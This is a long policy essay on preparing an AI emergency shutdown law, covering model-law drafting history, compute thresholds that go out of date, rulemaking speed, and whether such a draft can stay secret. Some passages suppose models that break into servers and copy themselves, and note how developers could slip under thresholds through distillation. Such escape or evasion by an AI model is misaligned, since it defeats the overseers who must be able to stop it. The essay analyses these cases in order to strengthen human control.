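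States took up the model act quickly. Seven had passed a version by late April 2002, according to California Healthline's *USA Today Debates CDC’s Model Bioterrorism Legislation*. By October, Gostin had counted bills in 36 states and the District of Columbia, and said that 20 of those states and the District had enacted a version or would do so shortly. His count is generous, since it includes laws merely influenced by the act and some that had not yet passed, but the result is still impressive for a text less than a year old.

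George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, thought the states were the wrong place to start. *Health Law* (2004) quotes his view that "public health policy should be national" and that Congress had enough constitutional authority to take the lead. In *Bioterrorism, Public Health, and Civil Liberties* (Annas, 2002), he also argued that an emergency does not necessarily require people to give up their civil liberties. Critics at opposite ends of politics shared his concern for civil liberties. The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* accepted that states needed new legislation but objected that the model act lacked basic checks and balances. The director of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills, called the act an "unprecedented legislative assault upon civil liberties".

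Annas's first objection applies even more strongly to AI, because a model can copy itself across a state border faster than any infection can spread. But in 2001 states had most of the legal power over public health, and they were willing to act. The drafter of an AI emergency law may likewise have to write it for California, because Congress has passed none.

The dispute over checks was partly about one clause. A declaration lasted 30 days, and the governor could renew it repeatedly. Gostin considered the legislature's power to end the emergency by majority vote a safeguard. But legislators first had to find that the danger had passed, a condition that Parmet (2003) quotes in *Quarantine Redux* and Gostin's summary leaves out. If they thought the danger was real but the governor was abusing the powers, the clause gave them no way to stop the abuse.

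According to Parmet, the CDC and national associations of governors, state legislators and health officials commissioned the act. Apart from the legislators, these were the people who would hold the new powers. Nobody represented the people who might be quarantined, and the drafters heard from them only after the first draft was out. An AI ministry that consulted only police, intelligence agencies and AI companies would make the same mistake, and would probably hear last from the hospitals and small firms that rely on the AI model.

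Outside experts aren't elected, so they have to earn acceptance in other ways. *Standardizing States of Emergency* (2021), a study based on archives and interviews with 34 experts, compared four model health laws produced between 1999 and 2007. The drafters used their legal expertise to show that their texts were technically sound. To win over politicians, they stressed that the texts were objective, representative and flexible. They succeeded to varying degrees.

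### The Uniform Law Commission

American states already have a permanent body that writes model laws, the Uniform Law Commission. It was founded in 1892, and its members are unpaid lawyers appointed by each state. Its best-known product is the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules for business transactions that every state has adopted in whole or in part.

Anyone can propose a subject. A study committee researches it, and if the Commission approves, a drafting committee hires an expert and invites observers from interested organisations. The drafting committee posts its drafts online. The full Commission then debates the act section by section at two or more annual meetings. Each state then casts one vote, and approval needs a majority of the states present and at least 20 votes.

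The uniform law process generally takes at least four years, according to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015). A committee that had begun work when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be finishing about now. The Uniform Law Commission's *All Committees* lists an AI Monitoring Committee that follows AI legislation. But none of the projects in its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) concerns frontier AI; they include deed fraud and pet custody after divorce. The Commission can move faster when amending an act it already maintains, as with its fast-track project on fraudulent cheques and wire transfers.

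The Commission's slow process does not guarantee better answers to the hardest questions. The Covid-19 pandemic showed that states needed to rewrite their emergency health laws again, and the Commission approved a Model Public Health Emergency Authority Act in July 2023, more than three years after the outbreak began. The drafting committee debated requiring a governor to get the legislature's approval to renew a declaration, and decided against it. Parmet had criticised the 2001 act on the same point. Diller (2024), in *Governors Slightly More Bound?*, calls the new act a disappointment on the whole. A longer process catches bad definitions and missing procedures, but how far to trust a governor is a political decision that four years of meetings will not settle.

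### Campaign groups, think tanks and AI companies

Campaign groups and think tanks write texts that governments have neglected, such as ControlAI's draft bill and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals. They can publish whatever they like and often take extreme risks more seriously than a ministry does. But they also want a particular result. A minister who adopted ControlAI's bill for its emergency direction would also adopt its ban on superintelligence. If the text fails in use, the group may lose donors, but voters cannot remove its staff.

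Their drafts can still become law almost unchanged. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years American state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied largely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 had become law. Industry groups and ALEC supplied many of the models. State legislators often have tiny staffs, so they are more likely to copy than a government with its own drafting office, but in a crisis even a large legislature has little time.

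AI companies have the most relevant knowledge. Their engineers know how to stop a model, where its copies run, and how long customers need to switch to something else. The companies have also begun to write proposals, including Anthropic's bill and the blueprint for federal AI law that OpenAI published in June 2026, while Obernolte and Trahan were revising their draft.

A company that expects to receive a shutdown order has reasons to want a high threshold, a slow procedure and a single federal law in place of stricter state ones. Some of what it wants, such as a quick appeal, is also good law. Legislators will find it hard to tell these provisions from the ones that only serve the company, and matching text is weak evidence of influence because two drafts can share a source. Anthropic's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic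 risk, but both drafters could have taken the figures from California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which used nearly the same ones. Once a number is in one statute, later drafters can copy it without explaining why it is the right number.

No single group has all the knowledge needed to draft an emergency law. A government could give the job to its own drafting lawyers and have an AI security institute supply the technical definitions. It could also require companies to describe in writing how they would carry out each kind of order. Publishing the draft would then let campaign groups, customers and the opposition criticize it, as critics did with the health act in 2001. I would have the companies give evidence but keep them off the drafting team.

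### Britain's War Book

Britain has more experience than most countries in maintaining emergency texts over decades. From 1911 its officials kept a War Book, which set out what each part of the government had to do when war came. By 1939 every department had its own manual with checklists, staff rosters and step-by-step instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing.

Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war. The Act allowed the government to make defence regulations without a new bill each time. Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, counts 377 of them by the end of the war, on subjects from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting. The government had prepared institutions as well as texts. For instance, a shadow Ministry of Economic Warfare became a real ministry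 as soon as war began.

The plan had one serious fault, which Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who had sat on the War Book's committee since 1935, described in his memoirs. Its drafters, he wrote, had assumed from the beginning that people with "no previous dealings with it" could operate it if necessary, and in 1939 this turned out to be false. Mason adds that ministers could not manage the measures either without knowing how each depended on the others. For example, an order to evacuate a city achieves little until somebody controls the trains.

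This is one man's account, but the same problem could arise with AI. An official might open a prepared order for the first time on Monday afternoon and tell the hosting company to cut the power at once. The order would be lawful, but cutting the power would erase the running model's memory, which held the best evidence of where the other copies went. An official who had rehearsed the case would have asked the company to disconnect the network first.

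Britain abandoned the War Book in 2004, the year of the Civil Contingencies Act. In April 2026 the head of the armed forces, Sir Richard Knighton, confirmed that the government was writing a new one. Mason thinks this will be much harder than updating the old one would have been. The officials of 1939 had lived through the emergency laws of the First World War and had seen governments use emergency powers against strikes between the wars. Today's officials lack that experience, and they have to design the powers, the plan and the wartime institutions together, under human rights laws that their predecessors did not face.

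Mason proposes an order of work that would also suit AI emergency laws. Working largely in secret, officials would first draft the powers and map how they depend on one another. They would then work out which measures the 2004 Act already allows and put as many of the rest as possible into the Defence Readiness Bill, which the government does not expect to introduce before 2027. Anything left over would go into a draft Emergency War Powers Bill for Parliament to debate as a crisis approached. Mason admits that the government might fail to win a majority at either stage.

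### The Center for AI Policy's model act

A text can lose the organization that maintains it much faster than the War Book did. The Center for AI Policy released a new version of its 2024 model act, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025, according to the Center's *Jason Green-Lowe*. The group was running out of money, and Green-Lowe, its director, appealed to donors, warning that it would have to close within 30 days and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* then reported that the group had shut down for lack of funding.

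The act itself is still available to copy, but no successor is publicly known to have taken responsibility for it. The last version predates both the break-ins of 2026 and the government's use of export controls against Anthropic. To keep the act current, the 2024 text let a federal administrator update its technical thresholds, but that administrator would not exist until Congress passed the act, so the draft could not be updated this way. A legislator who picked it up today would also have trouble finding out why a particular clause was there.

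The Uniform Commercial Code shows one way to fund a legal text's upkeep. A foundation paid for the original work in the 1940s, and income from licensing the text has since replenished the fund, which covers part of the cost of each revision. An AI emergency bill will never earn royalties, so its custodian would need a government budget or a donor willing to pay for many years of routine maintenance.

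### What a custodian needs

The custodian should be a named office rather than a person, because people change jobs. It would keep the current text, a record of the reasons for each clause, and a list of contacts at every large developer and hosting company. In Britain, it would make sense to put this office in the Cabinet Office, which already coordinates emergencies and has less interest in promoting AI than the technology department does. Creating the office by statute would make it harder to abolish by administrative decision.

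The work would cost little. Two lawyers, an engineer and someone to run exercises could probably do it, with help from an AI security institute. But it has to be funded. The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary in charge of its whole system without appropriating any money for it.

The office also needs to review the full text on fixed dates, and again after any serious incident or change in the surrounding law. In 2026, it would have held extra reviews after the export order in June and after OpenAI's disclosure in July. At the end of each review, a named official should either sign a dated statement that the text is still fit to use or replace the text.

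Exercises matter most, given what Wells found. They should include the minister who would sign the order, the parliamentary staff who would handle the bill, and engineers from a hosting company. Some participants should be new to their jobs, because the official on duty when a crisis starts may have taken the post only a week earlier. To find out what needs fixing, the custodian could hand a newcomer the prepared order in the morning and check whether a correct instruction reached the host by evening.

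A legislative committee could supervise all this without much effort. Once a year it would ask when the last exercise took place, what went wrong, and which clauses the office changed as a result.

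## Can a text written in advance keep up with AI?

Whoever maintains a prepared draft needs to know which parts will go out of date first. Provisions describing AI models, and the companies and agencies around them, may last only a year or two, while those on appeals and fines may last for decades because courts change slowly.

American export controls on supercomputers are a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, so revising the limit no longer helped, and for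 several years the controls were ineffective at best.

### The definition and the compute threshold

Most recent American texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used it as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition. According to LawAI's paper, the most capable models of 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would have had untested capabilities. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the number. The order is no longer in force, but the number is now in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

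As companies spend more on training, more models cross the computing threshold. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But better algorithms and data also let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

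Whether it is worse to cover too many models or too few depends on what the law does. If it makes companies write safety reports, covering 200 models wastes a lot of people's time. Under an emergency power, a covered company may have little to do until an order arrives, so covering too many models does less harm than missing the one that has escaped. The 10^26 threshold in a reporting law is a compromise made for a different purpose, so it may not suit an emergency law.

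Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Developers now rely more on synthetic data and on letting a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI, for example, used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this change threatens to undermine laws built around the scale of training. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, so drafters can't rely on an expert study for long either.

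### When an equally capable model falls below the line

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 January 2027, a developer finishes training a model with 10^27 operations, and officials discover that it can break into servers and copy itself onto them. The law covers this model, but how long will it be before someone can build an equally capable one with too few operations for the law to apply?

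Let C be the compute that the first model used, T the threshold, and r the factor by which the compute needed for the same capability falls each year. The wait in years is:

log(C / T) ÷ log(r)

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 for r, with an 80 per cent probability that it lies between 2 and 50. If r is 10, the wait is exactly one year, and an equally capable model could fall outside the law in January 2028. If r is 50, that could happen in August 2027, and if r is 2, not until the spring of 2030. The table also gives the wait for a smaller and a larger first model.

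| Yearly fall in compute needed | First model used 2 × 10^26 | First model used 10^27 | First model used 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2 years 1 month | 4 years 2 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 1 year 2 months |

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that one number can describe capability, and that somebody with enough skill wants to build the model that needs less compute. It also assumes that the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, as California's law and Ho's estimate both do.

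Ho has only limited confidence in the estimate. Published figures run from about 1.1 to 300, because companies often don't disclose their training compute and benchmarks become obsolete too quickly to show long trends. Some improvements may also help mainly in very large training runs, so a developer who stayed under the threshold might gain less from them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches its much higher figure partly by weighting capability levels according to its author's judgement. That rate would cut the wait to under seven months. Even at threefold a year, the law would have a gap after about two years, and legislatures often take longer than that to amend a statute.

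A developer could get below the threshold much sooner through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites an early demonstration in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's capabilities and used 3 per cent of the compute. At that ratio, a distilled version of the 10^27 model would need 3 × 10^25 operations, so someone could build it outside the law almost as soon as the original existed. Frontier models may not shrink so well, but a distilled version would still escape the law if it took less than a tenth of the original's compute. Maldonado reports that New York's frontier AI law originally covered distilled models but that amendments in March 2026 removed them.

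The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold will become outdated faster, because computing also gets cheaper. If, for illustration, prices halved every two years, the tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed would become about a fourteenfold fall in cost. Matching a $1 billion model would then cost less than $100 million in ten or eleven months. California's vetoed 2024 bill had a similar weakness. Its final version required both a minimum amount of compute and a cost above $100 million, and LawAI's paper points out that only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure.

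In an emergency, an official who wants a hosting company to disconnect a copied model would also have to show that its training took more than 10^26 operations. The developer may be the only one who knows. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies making reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. If someone else has since modified the copy, even the developer may be unsure. The draft could reverse the burden of proof, so that the power applies unless the developer or the host shows that the model is below the threshold.

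### Companies, off switches, agency names and cross-references

A list of company names would be out of date after the first merger or new laboratory, so drafters define the companies by formula instead. The FRONTIER Act defines "large" developers as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Spending limits go out of date as compute limits do, because a later developer can build an equally dangerous model for less money.

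The scope of the Center for AI Policy's model act narrowed considerably in a year. In the 2024 version, thezvi reports, a system entered the second of four tiers at 10^24 operations. The version that the Center for AI Policy (2025) released the following April exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Based on LawAI's figure of more than $100 million for 10^26 operations, 10^24 would have cost more than about $1 million in 2024. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, because the second tier carried lighter duties than the permits required in the tiers above it. Still, a legislator who had copied the first version would have regulated far more companies than the group wanted to a year later.

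A developer can suddenly lose control of its model. An order to the developer stops a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but it does little once the weights have leaked or anyone can download them. The 2024 act directed officials to consider that an open-source system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market".

The 2024 act's emergency section went beyond orders to developers. For up to a year without Congress, the president could suspend permits, seize weights, limit access to hardware or stop frontier AI work. Those powers would reach American hosting companies but not a laptop abroad. They also rest on assumptions about where the computing happens. One reader told thezvi that the act did not address training a frontier model on scattered machines, a possibility that recent research at Google had raised. thezvi expected that method to remain inefficient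 for some time, which was a reasonable guess, but it should be checked again before a law relies on it. Reasoning models also use much of their computing to answer each query, so a draft that lets officials stop only training will miss more of the activity every year.

Agency names are the easiest part of a prewritten law to fix, but drafters can easily forget to update them. A bill summarised by the Senate Commerce Committee would have authorised an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The government has since renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 uses the new name, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Adding "or its successor" covers a change of name, but not a case where the government abolishes the body without reassigning its work.

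References to other laws cause subtler problems. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU published its AI Act in July 2024, amended it in 2026 and will not have it fully in effect until 2028. A national draft that borrows a definition from the Act has to state whether it means the original wording or the wording as later amended. In the United States, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, a federal regulation must specify which version of a technical standard it adopts and cannot follow later versions automatically. Congress can write a statute that does follow later versions, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the *United States Pharmacopoeia*, including future editions. This keeps a law current without new legislation, but it also lets whoever writes the standard change what the law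 covers.

### Changing the threshold of a law in force

The usual way to keep such a law current is to let an agency change the details. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act gave an administrator that power and listed improvements in algorithmic efficiency as a reason to use it. It also required the administrator to review the thresholds for the high-concern tier by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. thezvi objected that nothing required the administrator to relax a threshold that had become unnecessary.

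The administrator would have had to use ordinary American rulemaking, which is slow. An agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them and publishes the final rule, then normally waits another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Van Arsdale and Frazier say the whole process takes from six months to more than four years, with internal averages of a year and a half at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls about 32-fold in a year and a half and about 3,000-fold in three and a half years. Changing one number should take less time than a typical rule, but a White House review can add several months if the rule is economically important.

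Congress can shorten the rulemaking process by setting a deadline or letting a rule take effect before the agency has read the comments. An agency can also skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Van Arsdale and Frazier mention an older case in which the government had relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because nobody could predict the market or the weather a month ahead. AI thresholds don't need weekly changes, but the case suggests that American law can accommodate frequent ones.

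The European Union has a faster procedure but has been slow to use it. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026 it still had not committed to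 a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The delay mattered more from 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 51 also lets the Commission place a particular model in the class whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This route would be more useful in an emergency because changing one model's status is much easier than getting governments to agree on a compute threshold for all of them.

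California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether and how to update three definitions, including "frontier model". The definitions change only if the legislature passes a bill. If an ordinary bill based on the first recommendations took effect in January 2028, the compute needed for a given capability might have fallen tenfold since the recommendations were made.

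The law also makes the advice more likely to favour keeping a compute threshold. California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists five things that the Department of Technology must take into account. Three of them are whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does much better on all three than a capability threshold, which does badly. Those priorities are sensible for a law about publishing safety plans, but in an emergency the model has already been trained, and the official mainly needs to know what it can do.

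### Wording that needs fewer updates

A definition based on capability avoids a threshold of operations that has to keep changing, and according to LawAI's paper it should last longer. But capability is hard to measure, and nobody can measure it until after training. The delay is a serious problem for a licensing system, but it hardly matters to an official dealing with a model that is already running. The difficulty of measurement is still a problem for that official. The 2024 model act would have required developers to test medium-concern systems every month and stop training if one reached 80 per cent on certain benchmarks. Ordinary models eventually pass most benchmarks, so a draft that names specific benchmarks will need revising nearly as often as one that names a number of operations.

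California's legislators tried to combine compute with capability in the May 2024 version of the bill that the governor later vetoed. It covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on that much compute in 2024. That would have closed the gap in the calculation above. But nobody released a model above 10^26 until 2025, so officials would have had no 2024 model to compare others with. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold each year, matching such a model in 2026 would take only about 10^24 operations, and the law would by now cover many ordinary systems.

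A threshold can also move with the field. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, with regular reviews, instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. This suits a regulator with a small staff but works much less well for an emergency power, because a model in the top 20 in 2027 may drop off the list in 2028 and still be just as dangerous. LawAI's paper discusses the related idea of covering models that regulators do not yet understand, much as American law treats any chemical missing from an official list as new. An emergency power limited to those models would also leave a gap, because thieves can steal a model that is well understood.

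Legislators could write a formula into the Act that automatically lowers the threshold every year, but the right rate is hard to choose. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell tenfold a year would be 10^23 after three years. If it should have fallen only twofold a year, the right figure would be about 1.25 × 10^25, and the law would be more than a hundred times too strict. A formula is still a reasonable fallback for a missed review if it uses one of the lower estimates of the rate and an official can override it.

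Some triggers, such as those based on harm, hardly go out of date. A threshold of ten deaths will not need updating by 2035, and a threshold of $100 million in damage will need only an adjustment for inflation. But the government has to wait for the harm to occur before it can use these triggers.

A purpose clause, which states what a law is for, helps a judge choose between two readings of an unclear word, but it cannot bring a value of 9 × 10^25 over a threshold of 10^26. The act that the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024 gave its purpose clause a larger role. It stated its aim as reducing major security risks, and it directed courts that found a part unconstitutional to rewrite that part to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution allowed. One critic read this as saying that AI was too frightening for the Constitution. thezvi defended the clause, but few judges would welcome being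 asked to draft legislation.

British drafters often put technical detail in a schedule at the end of an Act and let ministers amend it by order. In an AI emergency bill, the schedule could hold the thresholds, the tests and the names of agencies, while the body of the bill would set out who decides, what an emergency order can require and how a company can appeal. Whoever maintains the draft could then replace two pages without reopening arguments about the rest, and readers could see at once what had changed. Parliament is wary of letting ministers amend Acts, so the power should cover only the technical entries, and either House should be able to veto a change.

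Compute thresholds can still play a smaller role. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, another LawAI publication, treats a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny and recommends a mechanism for updating it. In an emergency law, a threshold could determine which companies must keep shutdown equipment and rehearse with the government. The power to issue an order should not depend on the threshold, and could cover any AI system that the official reasonably believes is copying itself without authorisation or can cause mass casualties, regardless of who trained it or how cheaply.

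### What broad wording costs

A definition written to last longer leaves more to the judgment of the person who applies it. A minister who can act against "any AI system" that seems dangerous can also threaten a company over something unrelated, as the Pentagon did in its contract dispute with Anthropic. thezvi raised the same worry about the 2024 act's permits, which depended on broad scoring criteria that the agency would write later. Officials could have used that discretion to favour established companies or to punish one they disliked.

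Broad wording also makes it harder for a company to know whether the law applies to it. LawAI's paper describes two kinds of waste when a definition is unclear: some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, and others break it by accident and get punished. Sending someone to prison for an accidental violation is plainly unfair. An emergency order is less unfair because the company can't commit the offence until an official has told it which system to stop. A drafter can therefore use broader wording in the power to issue orders than in an offence that applies automatically to everyone. Limiting how long each order lasts would still help.

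American drafters also have to consider how much the courts will let an agency decide. Until 2024, if a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable, federal courts had to accept that reading under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

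LawAI's paper illustrates the difference with a dispute about small electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for them, and in 2010 the department defined them as motors of a quarter to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today a judge would more likely choose whichever of the two definitions fit the statute better. An agency that updated the definition of "frontier model" without clear permission could therefore lose a similar case today.

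*Loper Bright* leaves Congress free to give that permission expressly. But the paper warns that an agency with authority to update a compute threshold might not be allowed to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. That would repeat the history of the supercomputer controls. Congress could instead let the agency define covered models by compute, capability or any other measure of the dangers the Act lists.

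A law that gives an agency very broad permission could also be challenged under two other doctrines. The first requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it makes rules. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935, but in a 2019 dissent Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress should have to make all the relevant policy decisions itself. The second, the major questions doctrine, requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining frontier AI could qualify as such a matter. Switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users very probably would.

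None of this would delay an order on the first day, but it could help a company get the order suspended within a week. A judge who is asked to suspend the order will consider, among other things, how likely the company is to win its case, and a company with a strong argument that the law never covered its model has a good chance of getting the suspension.

### Redrafting a text that is not yet law

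None of these updating clauses works until the law is enacted, so an unpassed draft keeps its old numbers until somebody rewrites it. The clause in the Center for AI Policy's proposed act had this problem.

Suppose officials finish a draft in January 2027 and set its threshold at 10^26 operations because a model with some worrying ability needs that much compute. Congress passes the draft unchanged during a crisis in January 2030. If the compute needed has fallen tenfold each year, the same ability now takes 10^23 operations, and the new Act does not cover models between the two figures. If it has only halved each year, the Act still does not cover models between about 1.25 × 10^25 and 10^26. The Secretary gains the power to correct the threshold when the President signs the bill, but an order issued that day has to use the old number, and even a six-month rulemaking would finish far too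 late.

Based on the threshold calculation, reviewing the numbers every six months seems about right. At Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. At the top of Ho's range, it falls about sevenfold in six months. The drafters can allow for the fall between reviews by setting the threshold lower in advance. If the correct figure today is 10^26 and the next review is six months away, they would write 3 × 10^25.

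Some events call for an immediate extra review. For example, if a leading company publishes the weights of a model it previously kept on its own servers, the drafters should check that their draft gives someone the power to order hosts to remove the weights.

The Center for AI Policy's act was only ever updated in this manual way. Besides the new spending limit, the 2025 version amended the emergency powers to include compensation for innocent parties, an improvement that a clause for updating thresholds would not have produced.

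People who borrow part of a model law can leave out the provisions that keep it up to date. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use part or all of the text. An office that took only the emergency powers, the obvious part to take in a crisis, would leave out the section that let the administrator change the thresholds. The definitions and the power to update them should therefore be in the same part of the bill as the emergency power, even if that means repeating them elsewhere. Each version should also show its date and the date of the next review on the first page, since old copies stay on websites and in office files long after they have been replaced.

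## Can the text be kept secret and still be legitimate?

Whoever keeps an AI emergency draft up to date must also decide who may read it. A government can publish the text, show it to a few legislators, or keep it secret until it is needed. The AI proposals of 2024 to 2026 are public, mostly because their sponsors wanted to pass them soon. A ministry preparing a bill for a crisis has reasons to keep it secret, some of them good.

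### The case for keeping quiet

Publishing an emergency plan can cause the disaster it is meant for. If a finance ministry published a bill to freeze bank deposits from Monday, depositors would empty their accounts on Friday. The US Treasury kept its 2008 bank plan confidential out of a similar fear. If word got out that ministers were about to seek the power to switch off a leading AI model, its business customers would all try to move to rival models at once, and the rivals might not have the capacity. Anyone who had stolen the model's weights would hurry to make more copies.

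Publishing the text also helps people avoid it. A developer could keep a training run just under a threshold of 10^26 operations, or move its servers abroad. A hostile state could see how long officials need to make a finding and plan an attack that takes less time. AI companies train their models on public documents, so an escaped model might have been trained on the shutdown procedure.

The wording can also reveal intelligence. If a draft suddenly gained a clause about AI attacks on one kind of water-pump controller, readers could guess what the security services had found. Attackers would learn of the weakness before engineers had fixed it.

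Officials also think more freely in private. No minister wants to spend a year without a crisis defending a draft that lets the government seize data centres, so if every draft had to be public, the ministry might write nothing. The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, so publishing a draft now would look like a change of policy. This reason for secrecy is less principled than the others but may matter more in practice.

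### What secrecy costs

Governments generally have to publish a law before they can punish anyone for breaking it. In 2005 security staff at Vienna airport stopped a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of forbidden articles was in an annex to a European regulation, and the EU had never published the annex. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex therefore could not impose obligations on individuals.

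An unpassed draft binds nobody, so this principle does not stop a ministry from keeping one secret. But a bill must become public when parliament votes on it, and a regulation must become public before a court can enforce it against the public. An order to a single company does not need the same publication, because the company learns of it on delivery. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with a private letter.

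Keeping a bill secret, then, only postpones its first outside reading until the crisis, which is the worst time to find mistakes. Anyone can find the faulty cross-references in ControlAI's bill, because the group published it. The lawyers who wrote the American model health act of 2001 dropped some of its criminal penalties after critics had read the first draft, and Norway's 2020 coronavirus bill changed within days of publication. Government lawyers working alone might catch a wrong section number, but they are much less likely to know that a hosting company cannot disconnect one customer without cutting off forty others.

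Secrecy also stops people from preparing. If the reluctant hosting company in the earlier example had read a draft law that covered its case, it could have changed its contracts years earlier to allow disconnection on a government order. A hospital could have arranged a backup for the software that depends on the model.

### Presidential Emergency Action Documents

The United States has kept secret emergency texts since the 1950s. Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs) are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress, including proposed legislation, that officials write in advance for a president to sign at once. The Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University that campaigns for more oversight of PEADs, traces them to the Eisenhower administration's plans for a Soviet nuclear attack. Later administrations extended them to other emergencies that stop the government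 from working normally.

No PEAD has leaked in about seventy years, and no president has declassified or used one. A government that wanted to keep an AI draft secret could therefore reasonably hope to succeed.

Outsiders know about PEADs only from other documents that mention them. Some early versions would have suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Others would have imposed martial law, censored the news, or permitted searches under a general warrant. One would have stopped production of the Federal Register, in which the government publishes its orders and regulations. A president who signed that document first could have issued the others with much less public notice.

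The best recent evidence comes from more than 500 pages that George W. Bush's presidential library released under freedom of information law. The library withheld another 6,000 pages in full. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that senior staff began a full review of the emergency documents in 2004, which one official called urgent because of "ongoing threats". Further reviews followed in 2006 and 2008. The administration added eight documents and apparently withdrew none, raising the total from 48 to 56, where it still stood in 2017.

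At least one of these documents, meant to carry out section 706 of the Communications Act, could matter in an AI emergency. Congress passed the section in its present form during the Second World War. It lets the President close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. An official on the National Security Council noted that this power was very broad, and the administration seems to have added three more documents on it. The Brennan Center worries that a president could apply the section to the internet. On that reading it might also cover a data centre's network connections, so the White House may already hold an unsigned order that could cut off an AI system. The President would still need a threat of war, and an accident at an American company would not count as one.

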